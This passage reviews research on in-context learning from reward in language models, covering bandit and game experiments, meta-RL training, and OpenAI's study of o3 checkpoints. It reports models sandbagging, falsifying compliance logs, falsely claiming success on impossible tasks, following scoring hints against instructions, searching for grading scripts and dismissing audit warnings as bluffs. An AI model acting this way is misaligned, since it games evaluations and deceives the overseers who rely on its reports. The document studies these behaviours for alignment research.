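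Models do much worse when they have to find out by trial and error which of several meaningless options gives the most reward. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on multi-armed bandits, with the history of choices and rewards in the prompt. In the main version, one of five buttons had a 60% chance of giving a reward of 1, and the others had a 40% chance.

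A player who always picks the button with the best average so far can easily get stuck on worse buttons. Suppose the player starts by trying each button once. The best button pays nothing on that first try 40% of the time, and at least one of the other four pays out 87% of the time. Both happen in about 35% of games. The player then never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero while another button's average is above zero and can never fall back to zero.

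GPT-4 often behaved like this player. It played 20 games of 500 rounds with the most basic prompt. In more than 60% of them, it picked the best button only a handful of times and then never again. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, by choosing all the buttons about equally often and never settling on the best one.

The researchers tried 32 prompt designs, though not all of them with GPT-4. The only combination of model and prompt that worked well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason before choosing, and a summary of how often each button had been pressed and its average payout. In 40 games of 200 rounds, this combination earned about as much as posterior sampling, the method that the network of Lee and colleagues learned to approximate. GPT-4 failed again when the raw history replaced the summary. It could therefore use averages sensibly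 but did not reliably calculate them from the raw history, or perhaps did not identify the need to.

Text prediction may contribute to the problem. A model that treats its own past choices as another person's would infer a preference for blue from forty presses of the blue button, and would press it again regardless of the rewards.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones do better. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) reports that language models can pick the best option from the evidence in small problems but do worse on moderately large ones. Reasoning models from the leading developers did better than other models of similar size from the same provider, and summary statistics again helped. Models were also good at proposing a few promising candidates from a large set of options described in text, where they could use what they already knew. A standard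 algorithm could then choose among them.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) replaced the buttons with ordinary inputs for the model to respond to. The context recorded each input, the model's prediction and the reward, but never the correct answer. Models improved as the record grew, but they did best when it kept only the predictions that had earned a reward. Such a record is much like the labelled examples in ordinary in-context learning, and it gives the model little chance to learn from its failures.

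These failures are compatible with the successes on the Game of 24. Arithmetic problems don't have random rewards, and the model already knows a lot about which steps might help. Always asking for a better answer worked about as well in that game as alternating that request with requests to explore, so the game seems to need little deliberate exploration. With the buttons, the model has only noisy rewards to learn from.

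Redirection would mostly depend on the kind of ability that the arithmetic problems require, because the training algorithm explores for the model by sampling many attempts. Weak exploration is a greater obstacle to finding an arbitrary rule. For example, if functions with an even number of lines earn a bonus and a model's first function has twelve lines, the model could keep writing twelve-line functions and earning the bonus without seeing a difference in reward that could reveal the rule.

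### How much of this exists before redirection

The first condition for a general objective is that the model can estimate what earns reward from unfamiliar kinds of evidence. Models with fixed weights partly meet it. They can use numbers labelled as rewards to improve their answers, and the experiment with unseen abstracts suggests that they can learn things from scores that they could not learn otherwise. In the experiments on gaming, low scores also outweighed a description of the grader. But almost all the prompts made clear that the numbers were rewards and asked the model to do better. These experiments did not test the harder task of recognising an invoice or a customer's complaint as evidence about how the model's work will be scored.

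It is also unclear how much of this ability comes from pretraining. Song and colleagues hypothesize that pretrained models already have it, but their experiments can't confirm this because all the models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, had received further training. The "base" scores in their tables are for the released model answering without the method. The models in the bandit and gaming experiments had also been trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the two o1 models to reason.

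The earlier experiments on base models provide only indirect evidence. Pan and colleagues included base models in their tests of task learning, but the prompts contained labelled examples. A label gives the correct answer, while a low score only indicates that the last answer was poor. A base model might therefore be able to learn from labels but not from scores.

McKee-Reid and colleagues describe the higher rates of gaming in more capable models as a scaling trend, and o1-preview found the rewarded answer in fewer rounds than the weaker models. Greater general ability could explain both results, but so could the reinforcement learning that o1-preview had received and GPT-4o mini had not. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a base model with a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning. The abstract task would suit this comparison because neither model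 could have seen the answers in training.

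## Experiments that train models to learn from reward across attempts

To find out what reinforcement learning adds to a model's ability to learn from its scores, researchers can train an openly released model to improve over repeated attempts, then compare it with the original model and with a copy of the original trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, tried an early version of this by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses by falling into a hole. The model never saw the map, only the record of its earlier moves and rewards. On 50 new maps, it reached the goal in about 10% of early games, and the paper reports a 900% improvement with experience. But the researchers mixed random moves into the first twenty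 games, starting with only random moves and gradually reducing them to none, so part of the rise could have come from removing the random moves. The model improved less on maps larger than any in training.

Without the random moves, the model settled into poor routes. Even with them, most of its failures came from walking the same loop until the game ended. As one remedy, Rentschler and Roberts proposed crediting each move with the rewards from later games as well as the current one. Two later projects, ORBIT and LaMer, did this.

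### Making exploration pay

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets a reward of 0 even if it reveals where the goal is. ORBIT and LaMer put several attempts at the same task into one context and train on their combined reward.

In ORBIT, which Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, the reward is the number of attempts that succeed. LaMer comes from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, and discounts later attempts. The return for an action at step t of attempt n is

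G = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + Σₘ₌ₙ₊₁ γᵐ⁻ⁿ g₀⁽ᵐ⁾

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the reward still to come in the current attempt, g₀⁽ᵐ⁾ is the total reward from a later attempt m, and γ is a discount factor, 0.6 by default.

Suppose a model has three attempts at a maze. If it rushes, it has a 30% chance of success each time. If it spends the first attempt looking around, it fails that attempt but has a 90% chance of success on each later one. Ordinary training scores each attempt separately, so rushing earns 0.3 and looking around earns 0. Under ORBIT's rule, rushing earns 0.9 over the three attempts and looking around earns 1.8. LaMer stops at the first success, and with γ = 0.6 rushing earns 0.48 and looking around earns 0.57. With γ = 0.3, rushing would again earn more, 0.38 compared with 0.28.

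This applies the training method from Duan and colleagues' *RL²* to a network that has already learned language and the rules of common games.

### ORBIT on unfamiliar games

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five games: Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed hidden preferences. They gave the model three attempts at each instance and prompted it to use what it had learned from earlier attempts.

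They then tested it on two games absent from training. In Maze, the model sees only the four neighbouring squares and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses at a code of three different digits between 1 and 6. After each guess it learns how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but misplaced. The maze or code stays the same over the three attempts. The February 2026 version of the paper gives these success rates on the third attempt:

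| Qwen3-8B | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's 59% success rate on Mastermind means that the model carried information over from earlier attempts. There are 120 possible codes and only nine possible replies to each guess, so even a perfect player can find at most 57 of the codes, or 48%, in a single attempt of three guesses.

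It may have done so through the simple rule of repeating any answer that had already won. Suppose the untrained model wins any single attempt at Mastermind 27% of the time. If it also followed this rule, it would win the third attempt 1 − 0.73³, or 61%, of the time. The same calculation for Maze gives 53%. Both figures are close to ORBIT's, so the rule could account for much of the gain. The calculation somewhat overestimates the rule's effect, because some mazes and codes are harder than others, and a model that fails a hard one once will probably fail it again.

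Results in Maze suggest something more than repetition. After two failures, the ORBIT model visited an average of 1.48 new squares on its third attempt, compared with 0.94 for the untrained model. But the model with ordinary training visited 1.27, so most of this increase didn't require training across attempts. Success rates for just the instances where the first two attempts failed would be more informative than the overall rates.

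Mastermind also resembles Wordle, one of the training games, which gives much the same kind of feedback with letters instead of digits. But practice with this kind of feedback isn't enough to explain ORBIT's result, because the ordinary training also included Wordle and left the model slightly worse at Mastermind than before.

Lin and colleagues also trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained more, mainly on the third attempt, and Qwen3-14B matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI, on average across the two games. For this part of the study, they reported whichever checkpoint had the best third-attempt success in the first 100 training steps, which biases the results upward. They did not give a 14B model ordinary training, so the comparison between the two methods relies on the 8B model. GPT-5.2 presumably never had ORBIT training, so there must be another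 way to reach the same level.

### LaMer and recovery from failure

LaMer shows learning from failure more clearly, because each series of attempts ends at the first success and the model cannot repeat a winning answer. After each failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. The next attempt has both the record of the failed attempt and the reflection in its context, and training reinforces reflections that precede a success.

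Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, in several environments, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the model must buy a product that fits a description. They compared LaMer with four ordinary training algorithms, of which GiGPO did best, using the same number of attempts per update for each method. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and by the third, as reported in the December 2025 version of the paper.

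| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, separate attempts | 7 → 13 | 5 → 9 | 1 → 2 |
| Untrained, with reflections | 6 → 12 | 6 → 10 | 3 → 4 |
| GiGPO, separate attempts | 42 → 44 | 52 → 55 | 73 → 75 |
| GiGPO, with record and reflections | by third: 48 | by third: 60 | by third: 74 |
| LaMer | 42 → 56 | 44 → 74 | 68 → 89 |

By its third attempt, the LaMer model had solved 54% of the MineSweeper boards it failed on the first. The GiGPO model solved only 6% of the boards it first failed when its attempts were separate. With the record and reflections, it solved about 18%, assuming that its first attempts were as good as before. In Webshop, the LaMer model recovered from 66% of its failures, and the GiGPO model recovered from no more than 7% in either setup. The gap was smallest in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible.

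The LaMer model did worse than the GiGPO model on first attempts at MineSweeper and Webshop. We would expect this if LaMer uses the first attempt partly to gather information, but a slightly weaker model would also score lower.

The untrained model gained almost nothing from its reflections. This is weak evidence about its ability to learn from failure, since a model that fails at Webshop 98% of the time may be unable to use the shop. The GiGPO model is a better comparison because it plays well but recovers from few of its failures.

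The reflections are not always sensible. In one example from the paper, the trained model lost by opening a cell with a mine. It noted this in its first reflection, but after failing a second time, it planned to open the same cell again. Still, the reflections seem to help. Models trained with only the reflections in context solved 56% of Sokoban puzzles by the third attempt, compared with 35% for models trained with only the raw record.

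Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore, including cleaning and heating objects, and tested on two others. On cooling an object, the success rate was 43% for the untrained model, 58% after ordinary training and 81% with LaMer. On moving two objects, the rates were 21%, 36% and 50%. Cooling something in a fridge is a lot like heating it in a microwave, so the training and test tasks are much more similar here than in ORBIT's transfer from Minesweeper to mazes.

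### What ordinary training leaves out

In both projects, ordinary training made models better at the tasks they practised but did little to help them learn from a failed attempt, so it may not produce this ability by default. The likely reason is that each training context contained only one attempt and therefore no earlier failure to learn from. Part of the deficit may also come from the test format, since contexts with several attempts were new to these models.

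But "ordinary" here means one attempt at a game per context. If developers train coding agents to revise their code after failed tests, each episode already contains several attempts, and an early failure can show the agent what the tests check and help it earn reward later. Such training may be closer to ORBIT than to the baseline that ORBIT beat.

These models also mostly learned about the game rather than the reward. The prompts for Maze and Mastermind state the goal, so the model only has to find the map or the code. Frozen Lake is closer to inferring what a grader rewards, because only reward marks the goal square. A model could learn to explore mazes very well and still fail to detect a bonus for writing functions with an even number of lines.

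Whether this training created new mechanisms depends on what a base model could already do with suitable prompting or a small intervention. Neither project tested this. Lin and colleagues used one prompt for the model before their training, and Jiang and colleagues used three prompting methods. Both projects started from released models that had already been trained beyond the base stage. The direct comparisons of base and trained models come from a different area, mostly mathematics.

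### Sampling a base model many times

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. They measured this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k independent attempts is right. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

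The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 5% of the time and the second 1%. After training, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, training has raised the average success rate from 3% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model still solves only the first.

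Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems that the models solved in one school mathematics benchmark. The base model solved 25 of these, and at least one of its attempts contained correct reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The trained models' solutions were also within the range of what the base models already produced. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, and that it often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in games, where ordinary training left models with less varied play than LaMer did.

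The conclusion is disputed. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite for training with a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and name training over many turns of interaction as one way to go beyond the base model. ORBIT and LaMer train models this way.

Pass@k is a poor measure of learning from reward because the attempts are independent, so the model never sees an earlier answer or its score. Training could add or remove an ability to learn from scores without changing pass@k. Applying the measure to whole series of attempts would not help, because taking the best of many series hides how much a model improves within one series, which is what matters for learning. In Mastermind, for example, three different random guesses find the code 2.5% of the time, so a player who guesses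 at random would solve more than 99% of codes at k = 256.

### Steering a base model

Another approach is to intervene in the base model and see how much of the trained model's performance this recovers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) did this in three steps in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. The figures below are from the 2026 conference version.

First, they sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, based on the model's activations. The categories are meant to capture operations such as checking a result or backtracking. Second, they fitted a vector for each category that makes the base model more likely to continue as the trained model would when added to the base model's activations. Third, they had the base model generate the solution while the trained model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted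 different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

For four models trained from Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning alone, this steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap between the base and the trained model on three sets of mathematics problems. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved 61% of the problems, the steered version 82% and the trained model 96%. The steering was applied to only about 5 to 12% of tokens. In tests on two of the models, choosing categories at random cut the recovery to 20 to 28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

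Steering recovered only 11% of the gap for models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure could also mean their method finds poor vectors for imitation-trained models.

This is the strongest recent evidence that reinforcement learning reuses what the model learned in pretraining. However, steering did worse than average for the two larger models (7 and 32 billion parameters) on the two harder sets of problems, where it recovered only about half of the gap. The rest of the gap could come from mechanisms that reinforcement learning created, or from pretrained mechanisms that a handful of vectors can't activate.

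*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) similarly found that a model can have a representation without using it. A vector computed from a base model's activations made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. The two models therefore share the representation, but further training changed its effect.

This split matters more for learning from reward than for mathematics, because most of the skill in a bandit problem is knowing when to stop trying new machines and settle on one. In Venhoff and colleagues' method, timing decisions come from the trained model, which has to run alongside the base model throughout. If the same method made a base model explore as well as an ORBIT model does, the trained model would have supplied the decision about when to stop exploring. The mathematics problems also involve no scores or second attempts,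 so the result can't show directly whether a base model could learn from reward across attempts.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A decisive experiment would start from a true base model and train two copies with the same number of attempts, one with ordinary single-attempt rewards and one with rewards summed over a series of attempts. It would then test both copies on arbitrary reward rules absent from training, such as the even-lines bonus.

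For each model M, the researchers would measure

L(M) = improvement with true scores − improvement with shuffled scores

In the shuffled version, the context contains the same attempts with the scores attached to the wrong ones. Subtracting the improvement in this version removes any improvement from seeing old answers or just trying again, and leaves the improvement from learning from the scores.

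They would then try to raise L for the base model with better prompts, including examples of successful searches for other rules, and by adding vectors to its activations. To keep the trained model from again supplying the skill, they would have to fit the vectors on other rules and use only the base model's own activations or a fixed schedule to determine when to apply them.

Suppose true scores improve the performance of the model trained on series by 40 points. If the base model improved by 38 points with the best prompt or vector, that would be evidence against new machinery, while an improvement of only 5 would be evidence for it. The copy with ordinary training would show whether that training also produces the ability.

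The experiment should also test inferring a rule from scores separately from exploring to get those scores. In one version, every model would receive the same record of attempts and scores, including both odd and even line counts, and write only the next function. In the other, each model would make all its own attempts. A base model that does well in the first version and badly in the second can already infer a rule from scores but lacks a way to find the evidence.

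## How reasoning about graders changed during OpenAI's o3 training

Experiments on small games can isolate what one kind of training adds, but the leading developers train their models on a much wider mixture of tasks and graders. OpenAI has published observations from one such run, the training of its reasoning model o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) compares checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. They come from a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to make the model more capable and preceded any safety training, so safety training did not cause the changes between them.

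### What counts as metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. In one of their test scenarios, Log Falsification, the model keeps records at a treatment plant and has to log values above a required limit. A late o3 checkpoint metagamed in this scenario when it considered whether a scoring program would look for certain keywords in its reply. Reasoning about an inspector in the story would not count as metagaming, because the inspector is part of the scenario.

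Metagaming is broader than awareness of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A metagaming model need not decide whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and its guesses may be wrong. The broad definition avoids the question of which setting the model thinks it is in. That question often had no clear answer, because the late checkpoint might mention both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in a single passage. The researchers also tried steering the model's activations along a direction meant to separate evaluation from deployment. The results were mixed, and in some tests steering either way removed the misaligned behavior. They take this as support for the view that the model doesn't organize its reasoning around that contrast.

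An automated monitor flagged metagaming in the chains of thought, and other automated graders checked for narrower signs in particular scenarios. The published rates are the share of attempts containing any such reasoning, so a passing remark can count as much as pages of speculation.

The model's vocabulary made judging harder, because a monitor that took some of its words literally would miss some metagaming. Over training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers found these terms only after extensive manual reading. It also wrote "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely for anything related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

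### The rise during training

The alignment evaluations came from earlier work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The capability evaluations were OpenAI's own sets of hard engineering tasks. The share of attempts in which the model stated that it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations, although this training included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on the capability evaluations. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both.

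The model therefore distinguished between the two kinds of evaluation rather than simply calling everything a test, and it reasoned about scoring more often in both.

The model's ability to recognise evaluations seems to have changed much less. When the researchers showed it transcripts and asked whether they came from evaluations or real use, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. They suggest that training may have changed how inclined the model was to raise the subject more than its ability to recognise a test. We would expect this if training redirects an existing ability. But the comparison begins with a checkpoint from o3's training, so it can't show that the base model already had the ability.

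The researchers looked more closely at five alignment environments, chosen for technical convenience. In one, the model privately answers a survey that will help determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board that will refuse it those powers if the answers seem too power-seeking. The environment tests whether the model changes its answers in the copy. As training went on, the model reasoned about more kinds of oversight and a wider range of hypotheses about what the environment rewarded. In one chain of thought, it tried to work out which answers would count as correct and wrote that it cared only about its grade for the conversation.

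The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as training went on. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found the same increase between an early and a late checkpoint of this run. When the models could run commands, they searched for grading scripts or similar files in roughly a quarter to a third of attempts. That count includes attempts where a model opened a grading script it came across while exploring, so it doesn't show that the models intended to cheat.

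Successful reward hacking, meaning high scores obtained by exploiting the grader, remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so frequent rewards for cheating probably can't explain the rise in metagaming. Guessing how the grader works can also help with honest work. For example, a programmer might consider which unusual inputs a hidden test could contain and handle them properly. The premise that correct guesses about scoring earn more reward could therefore hold without any misbehavior.

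Alternatively, metagaming may not have helped but may have been tied to something that did, such as careful checking, in which case the update would strengthen both. An irrelevant pattern would be as likely to become less common as more common, so a steady rise across many environments is hard to attribute to chance.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalized metagaming also increased over time in newer training runs at OpenAI. In another experiment, safety-trained models reasoned more about the reward process after further capability training, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya did not investigate this in depth.

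### Reasoning length and reversed incentives

A longer chain of thought is more likely to include a remark about graders, even if the model's tendency to make such remarks hasn't changed. Suppose every 1,000 tokens had an independent 10% chance of containing one. Doubling the length from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens would then raise the share of attempts with at least one remark from 19% to 34%. In the Log Falsification environment, however, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. Length therefore can't explain the rise there, though it may contribute in other environments.

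The second control used a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The prompt tells the model that it is in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment. In the reversed version, scoring below the same threshold blocks deployment. Evaluation awareness, measured in many ways, rose significantly over training in the original version but not in the reversed one.

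If the word "evaluation" alone triggered the reasoning, the reasoning should have increased in both versions. In the reversed version, answering well both completes the task and allows deployment, so guessing the purpose of the test would hardly affect the model's decision. The guess matters in the original version because these aims conflict. The result suggests that the model thinks about the evaluation when this could change its decision. But the model may instead have learned to deliberate whenever a prompt contains conflicting incentives, whether or not reward is involved.

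### Unchanged actions and mistaken guesses

More reasoning about reward often did not lower the rate of misaligned actions. In the survey, the rate fluctuated during training and ended close to where it started. In many of the other alignment environments, it rose or stayed high even though metagaming was common. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model often correctly identified an alignment evaluation, reasoned about it at length and still took the misaligned action.

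At the late checkpoint, the model took the misaligned action in 95.2% of attempts at the Log Falsification test. If it was trying to satisfy the test's designers, it almost always misjudged what they wanted. The prompt strongly pushed the model to keep the plant running, so it may have inferred that obedience would be rewarded.

One of the researchers suggested a similar explanation in an online discussion. At this stage the model had trained only on capability tasks, where it usually earned reward by following instructions and completing the task. In an alignment evaluation, it would often look for an interpretation in which the developers wanted the misaligned action. In the sandbagging test, for instance, it sometimes concluded that the developers were checking whether it was cunning enough to answer badly on purpose. Its reasoning might also mention having lost marks for honesty on a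 similar task, though such memories may be invented.

This would be task inference using a prior from training in a setting where that prior no longer holds. A model that guesses what its grader rewards may guess wrong, and a wrong guess can lead to bad behavior even in a test designed to reward good behavior.

The researchers also looked for the malicious character that appears in some models after narrow training on bad behavior, and found no sign of it. This is evidence against one version of the route in which training favors a particular kind of author. Training could still favor an author who only tries to get a high score, since such a character has no reason to talk about harming people.

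### From the late checkpoint to the released model

o3 went through further training, including safety training, between the late checkpoint and its release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the following percentages for three of the environments, with the late checkpoint first and the released model second.

| Environment | Attempts with metagaming | Attempts with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
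| Impossible coding task | 62.1 → 58.3 | – |
| Log Falsification | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Sandbagging test | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

The impossible coding task gives the model a software problem that has no solution and tests whether it falsely claims success. Metagaming hardly changed in this task. In Log Falsification, metagaming and falsification both nearly disappeared, while in the sandbagging test, metagaming and sandbagging both increased. So safety training did not simply remove one general tendency to reason about graders.

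Log Falsification may have improved because the model learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or because it kept reasoning about oversight but stopped writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on ways to distinguish these explanations. They also point out that safety training can leave metagaming in place if a model that guesses wrong only has to adjust its idea of what the environment rewards, which may be easier to learn than a different reason for acting.

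The sandbagging result is harder to connect to reward. The released model deliberately underperformed, seemingly at least partly because of the threatened consequences for its deployment or capabilities, and it continued to do so when the researchers varied the setup. The late checkpoint's chain of thought described its sandbagging as a demonstration of cunning, but similar variations did not clearly support that explanation. The two models may therefore have sandbagged for different reasons.

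### An instruction that conflicts with a hint

In a realistic scenario, it is hard to tell whether a model is reacting to the story, to signs of a test or to the reward. The toy environment removes most of the story. The model only has to output a number, and the prompt contains an instruction and a hint about scoring. The gaming rate is how often the model follows the hint and gives an odd number, against the instruction. The researchers could change a few words at a time without raising the question of whether the scenario was real.

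The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. The wording of the instructions greatly affected the rates, but the late checkpoint's rate was the highest of the three across paraphrases.

The researchers renamed the field that held the hint to check whether the model used the hint only because it was so conspicuous that it seemed meant to be used. The model did not follow the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss". When the field was called "score" or "grade", the model followed the hint increasingly often over training. It was responding at least partly to what the words meant, not just to the presence of a hint. The model also did not follow the hint when the field was called "evaluation", which is harder to explain because an evaluation, unlike a cost or loss, isn't something to minimise. That name may have made the prompt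 look more like a test of obedience.

A good test for a general objective would change only the model's estimate of what earns reward, and changing "reward" to "cost" in the prompt comes close to this. But all these prompts come from one tiny task and the hints are explicit, so the experiment shows little about whether the model would use a less familiar clue, such as an invoice, in another kind of work.

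The late checkpoint also followed hints that took considerable effort to read. In one version, the researchers encoded the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable, and the model decoded it through reasoning alone.

Other variants tested whether the model had simply misunderstood. The prompts stated that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, with increasing emphasis, that the developers did not want it. The late checkpoint still followed the hint some of the time. It also did so when told that almost every response would be checked for compliance, and when warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. The model often concluded that the warning was a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

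A model can ignore an audit and still be pursuing reward. Suppose an odd number earns 1 unless an auditor catches it, in which case it earns 0, and an even number always earns 0. With a 95% chance of an audit, the odd number still earns 0.05 on average. The audit would change the best choice only if it brought a penalty, and the audit notice did not mention one. The post also warns that a model may not treat the prompt's statements as true, so the results partly measure which interpretation of a contradictory prompt the model adopts.

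A simpler explanation for some of the difference between checkpoints is that the late one follows instructions less reliably. Højmark and colleagues found that it did worse than the early one on IFEval, a standard instruction-following test that doesn't involve graders. A model that follows instructions less reliably will give more odd numbers when told to give an even one. This may inflate the late checkpoint's rate, but it can't explain why the name of the field mattered.

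The increase was also less consistent in other tests. Højmark and colleagues compared the two checkpoints on five tasks that put information about reward or a grader in the prompt or workspace, or asked the model what it optimised for. One task closely resembled the toy environment. Each checkpoint showed more reward-seeking than the other on two tasks, and they tied on the fifth. The toy environment results are therefore clear evidence that the late checkpoint could follow a scoring hint over an instruction, but weaker evidence that training strengthened this preference in general.

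The post's author thinks safety training did not completely remove this tendency from the released o3, and expects that the model often ignores the hint because it recognises a test. The model mentions this explicitly and at length in its chain of thought. The author had not yet tested whether that reasoning caused the model's choice in the toy environment, but earlier experiments found that o3's stated awareness of being tested affected how often it misbehaved in the alignment evaluations.

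### What a mention of reward can mean

Turner's 2022 essay disputed the idea that reinforcement learning naturally produces agents that pursue reward. He later argued that the behavior of newer models hadn't proved him wrong, because most of what people call reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. He regards this as different from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake.

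Turner thinks that even writing "to get higher reward, I should do X" doesn't reveal a model's primary motive. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from pretraining text, in which AIs often talk about reward. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else or as an end in itself.

The o3 transcripts are hard to interpret because the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. The reading that reward meant only doing the requested task well fits the toy environment less well than others, since the model should then have followed the instruction. One participant in the discussion of Turner's argument proposed a looser reading, in which o3 tries to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, but its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. That could explain why o3 follows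 scoring hints without implying that it would seize control of the reward signal if it could.

A model that repeats a pattern from pretraining could still be seeking reward, since it may be imitating an AI character who tries to get reward. Reinforcement learning could lead to this by favoring that character as the author the model imitates.

In the toy environment, the model chooses between getting reward and finishing the task, which is almost exactly the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The late checkpoint sometimes chose reward, but its choice depended heavily on wording, and giving an odd number doesn't interfere with the process that assigns reward. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Turner's main claim, but it supports the weaker claim that beliefs about reward can guide the model's actions.

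The chain of thought also doesn't reveal whether the model sought reward as a means or as an end. Researchers would normally test this by giving the model a situation in which the two motives lead to different choices. In almost any such situation, the late checkpoint speculated at length about what the testers wanted it to think, and then about what they wanted it to think they wanted. According to the post, nobody can yet tell which kind of reward-seeker this model was.

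### Inference without clear pursuit

Højmark and colleagues distinguish metagaming from reward-seeking because a model can infer what a grader wants and still do something else. A model can also seek reward without metagaming if everything it believes about the grader comes from the scenario itself.

One transcript shows how hard it is to distinguish understanding a grader from trying to please it. The prompt told the late checkpoint that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The model noted that it needed double quotes for a good score. It then considered whether the real purpose was to test if it would obey the leadership at the expense of its grade, and it submitted single quotes. It may have understood the grader and declined to please it, or it may have decided that the hidden test was the real grader and tried to please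 that instead.

Such clear cases were rare. Most chains of thought moved back and forth between many hypotheses, and Højmark and colleagues could seldom attribute the final action to any one of them. They had another model label whether each attempt explicitly aimed to satisfy a grader, and whether that aim best explained the action. On both the alignment evaluations and the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, these rates stayed roughly flat between the early and late checkpoints, even as metagaming rose. The labels are noisy, but they give less support for an increase in trying to satisfy graders than for an increase in reasoning about them.

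The inference spread to alignment scenarios unlike anything in this stretch of training, and it responded to incentives. But in the same online discussion, the researchers reported almost no reasoning about oversight in very simple coding tasks and single-turn chats. They also found almost none in about 100 tasks where the user explicitly authorised something that would otherwise be alarming, such as deleting files. The one exception was a request to write a realistic phishing email for a training course, where it was less obvious that compliance was acceptable. The pattern looks more like a strategy the model uses when it is uncertain what will score well than a constant preoccupation with reward.

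Metagaming also seems to be rare in ordinary use, at least in what models write. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. These samples probably involved newer models with safety training, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for the o3 checkpoints.

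The detailed measurements come from a single training run and cover only what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Early checkpoints could have considered the grader without mentioning it, so part of the rise could be a change in what the model wrote rather than in what it considered. Testing whether the inferences controlled the model's actions requires changing what it believes about its grader and observing what it does, as Højmark and colleagues did with checkpoints from the same run. Counting more transcripts would not resolve either question.

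## Experiments that change what a model believes the grader rewards

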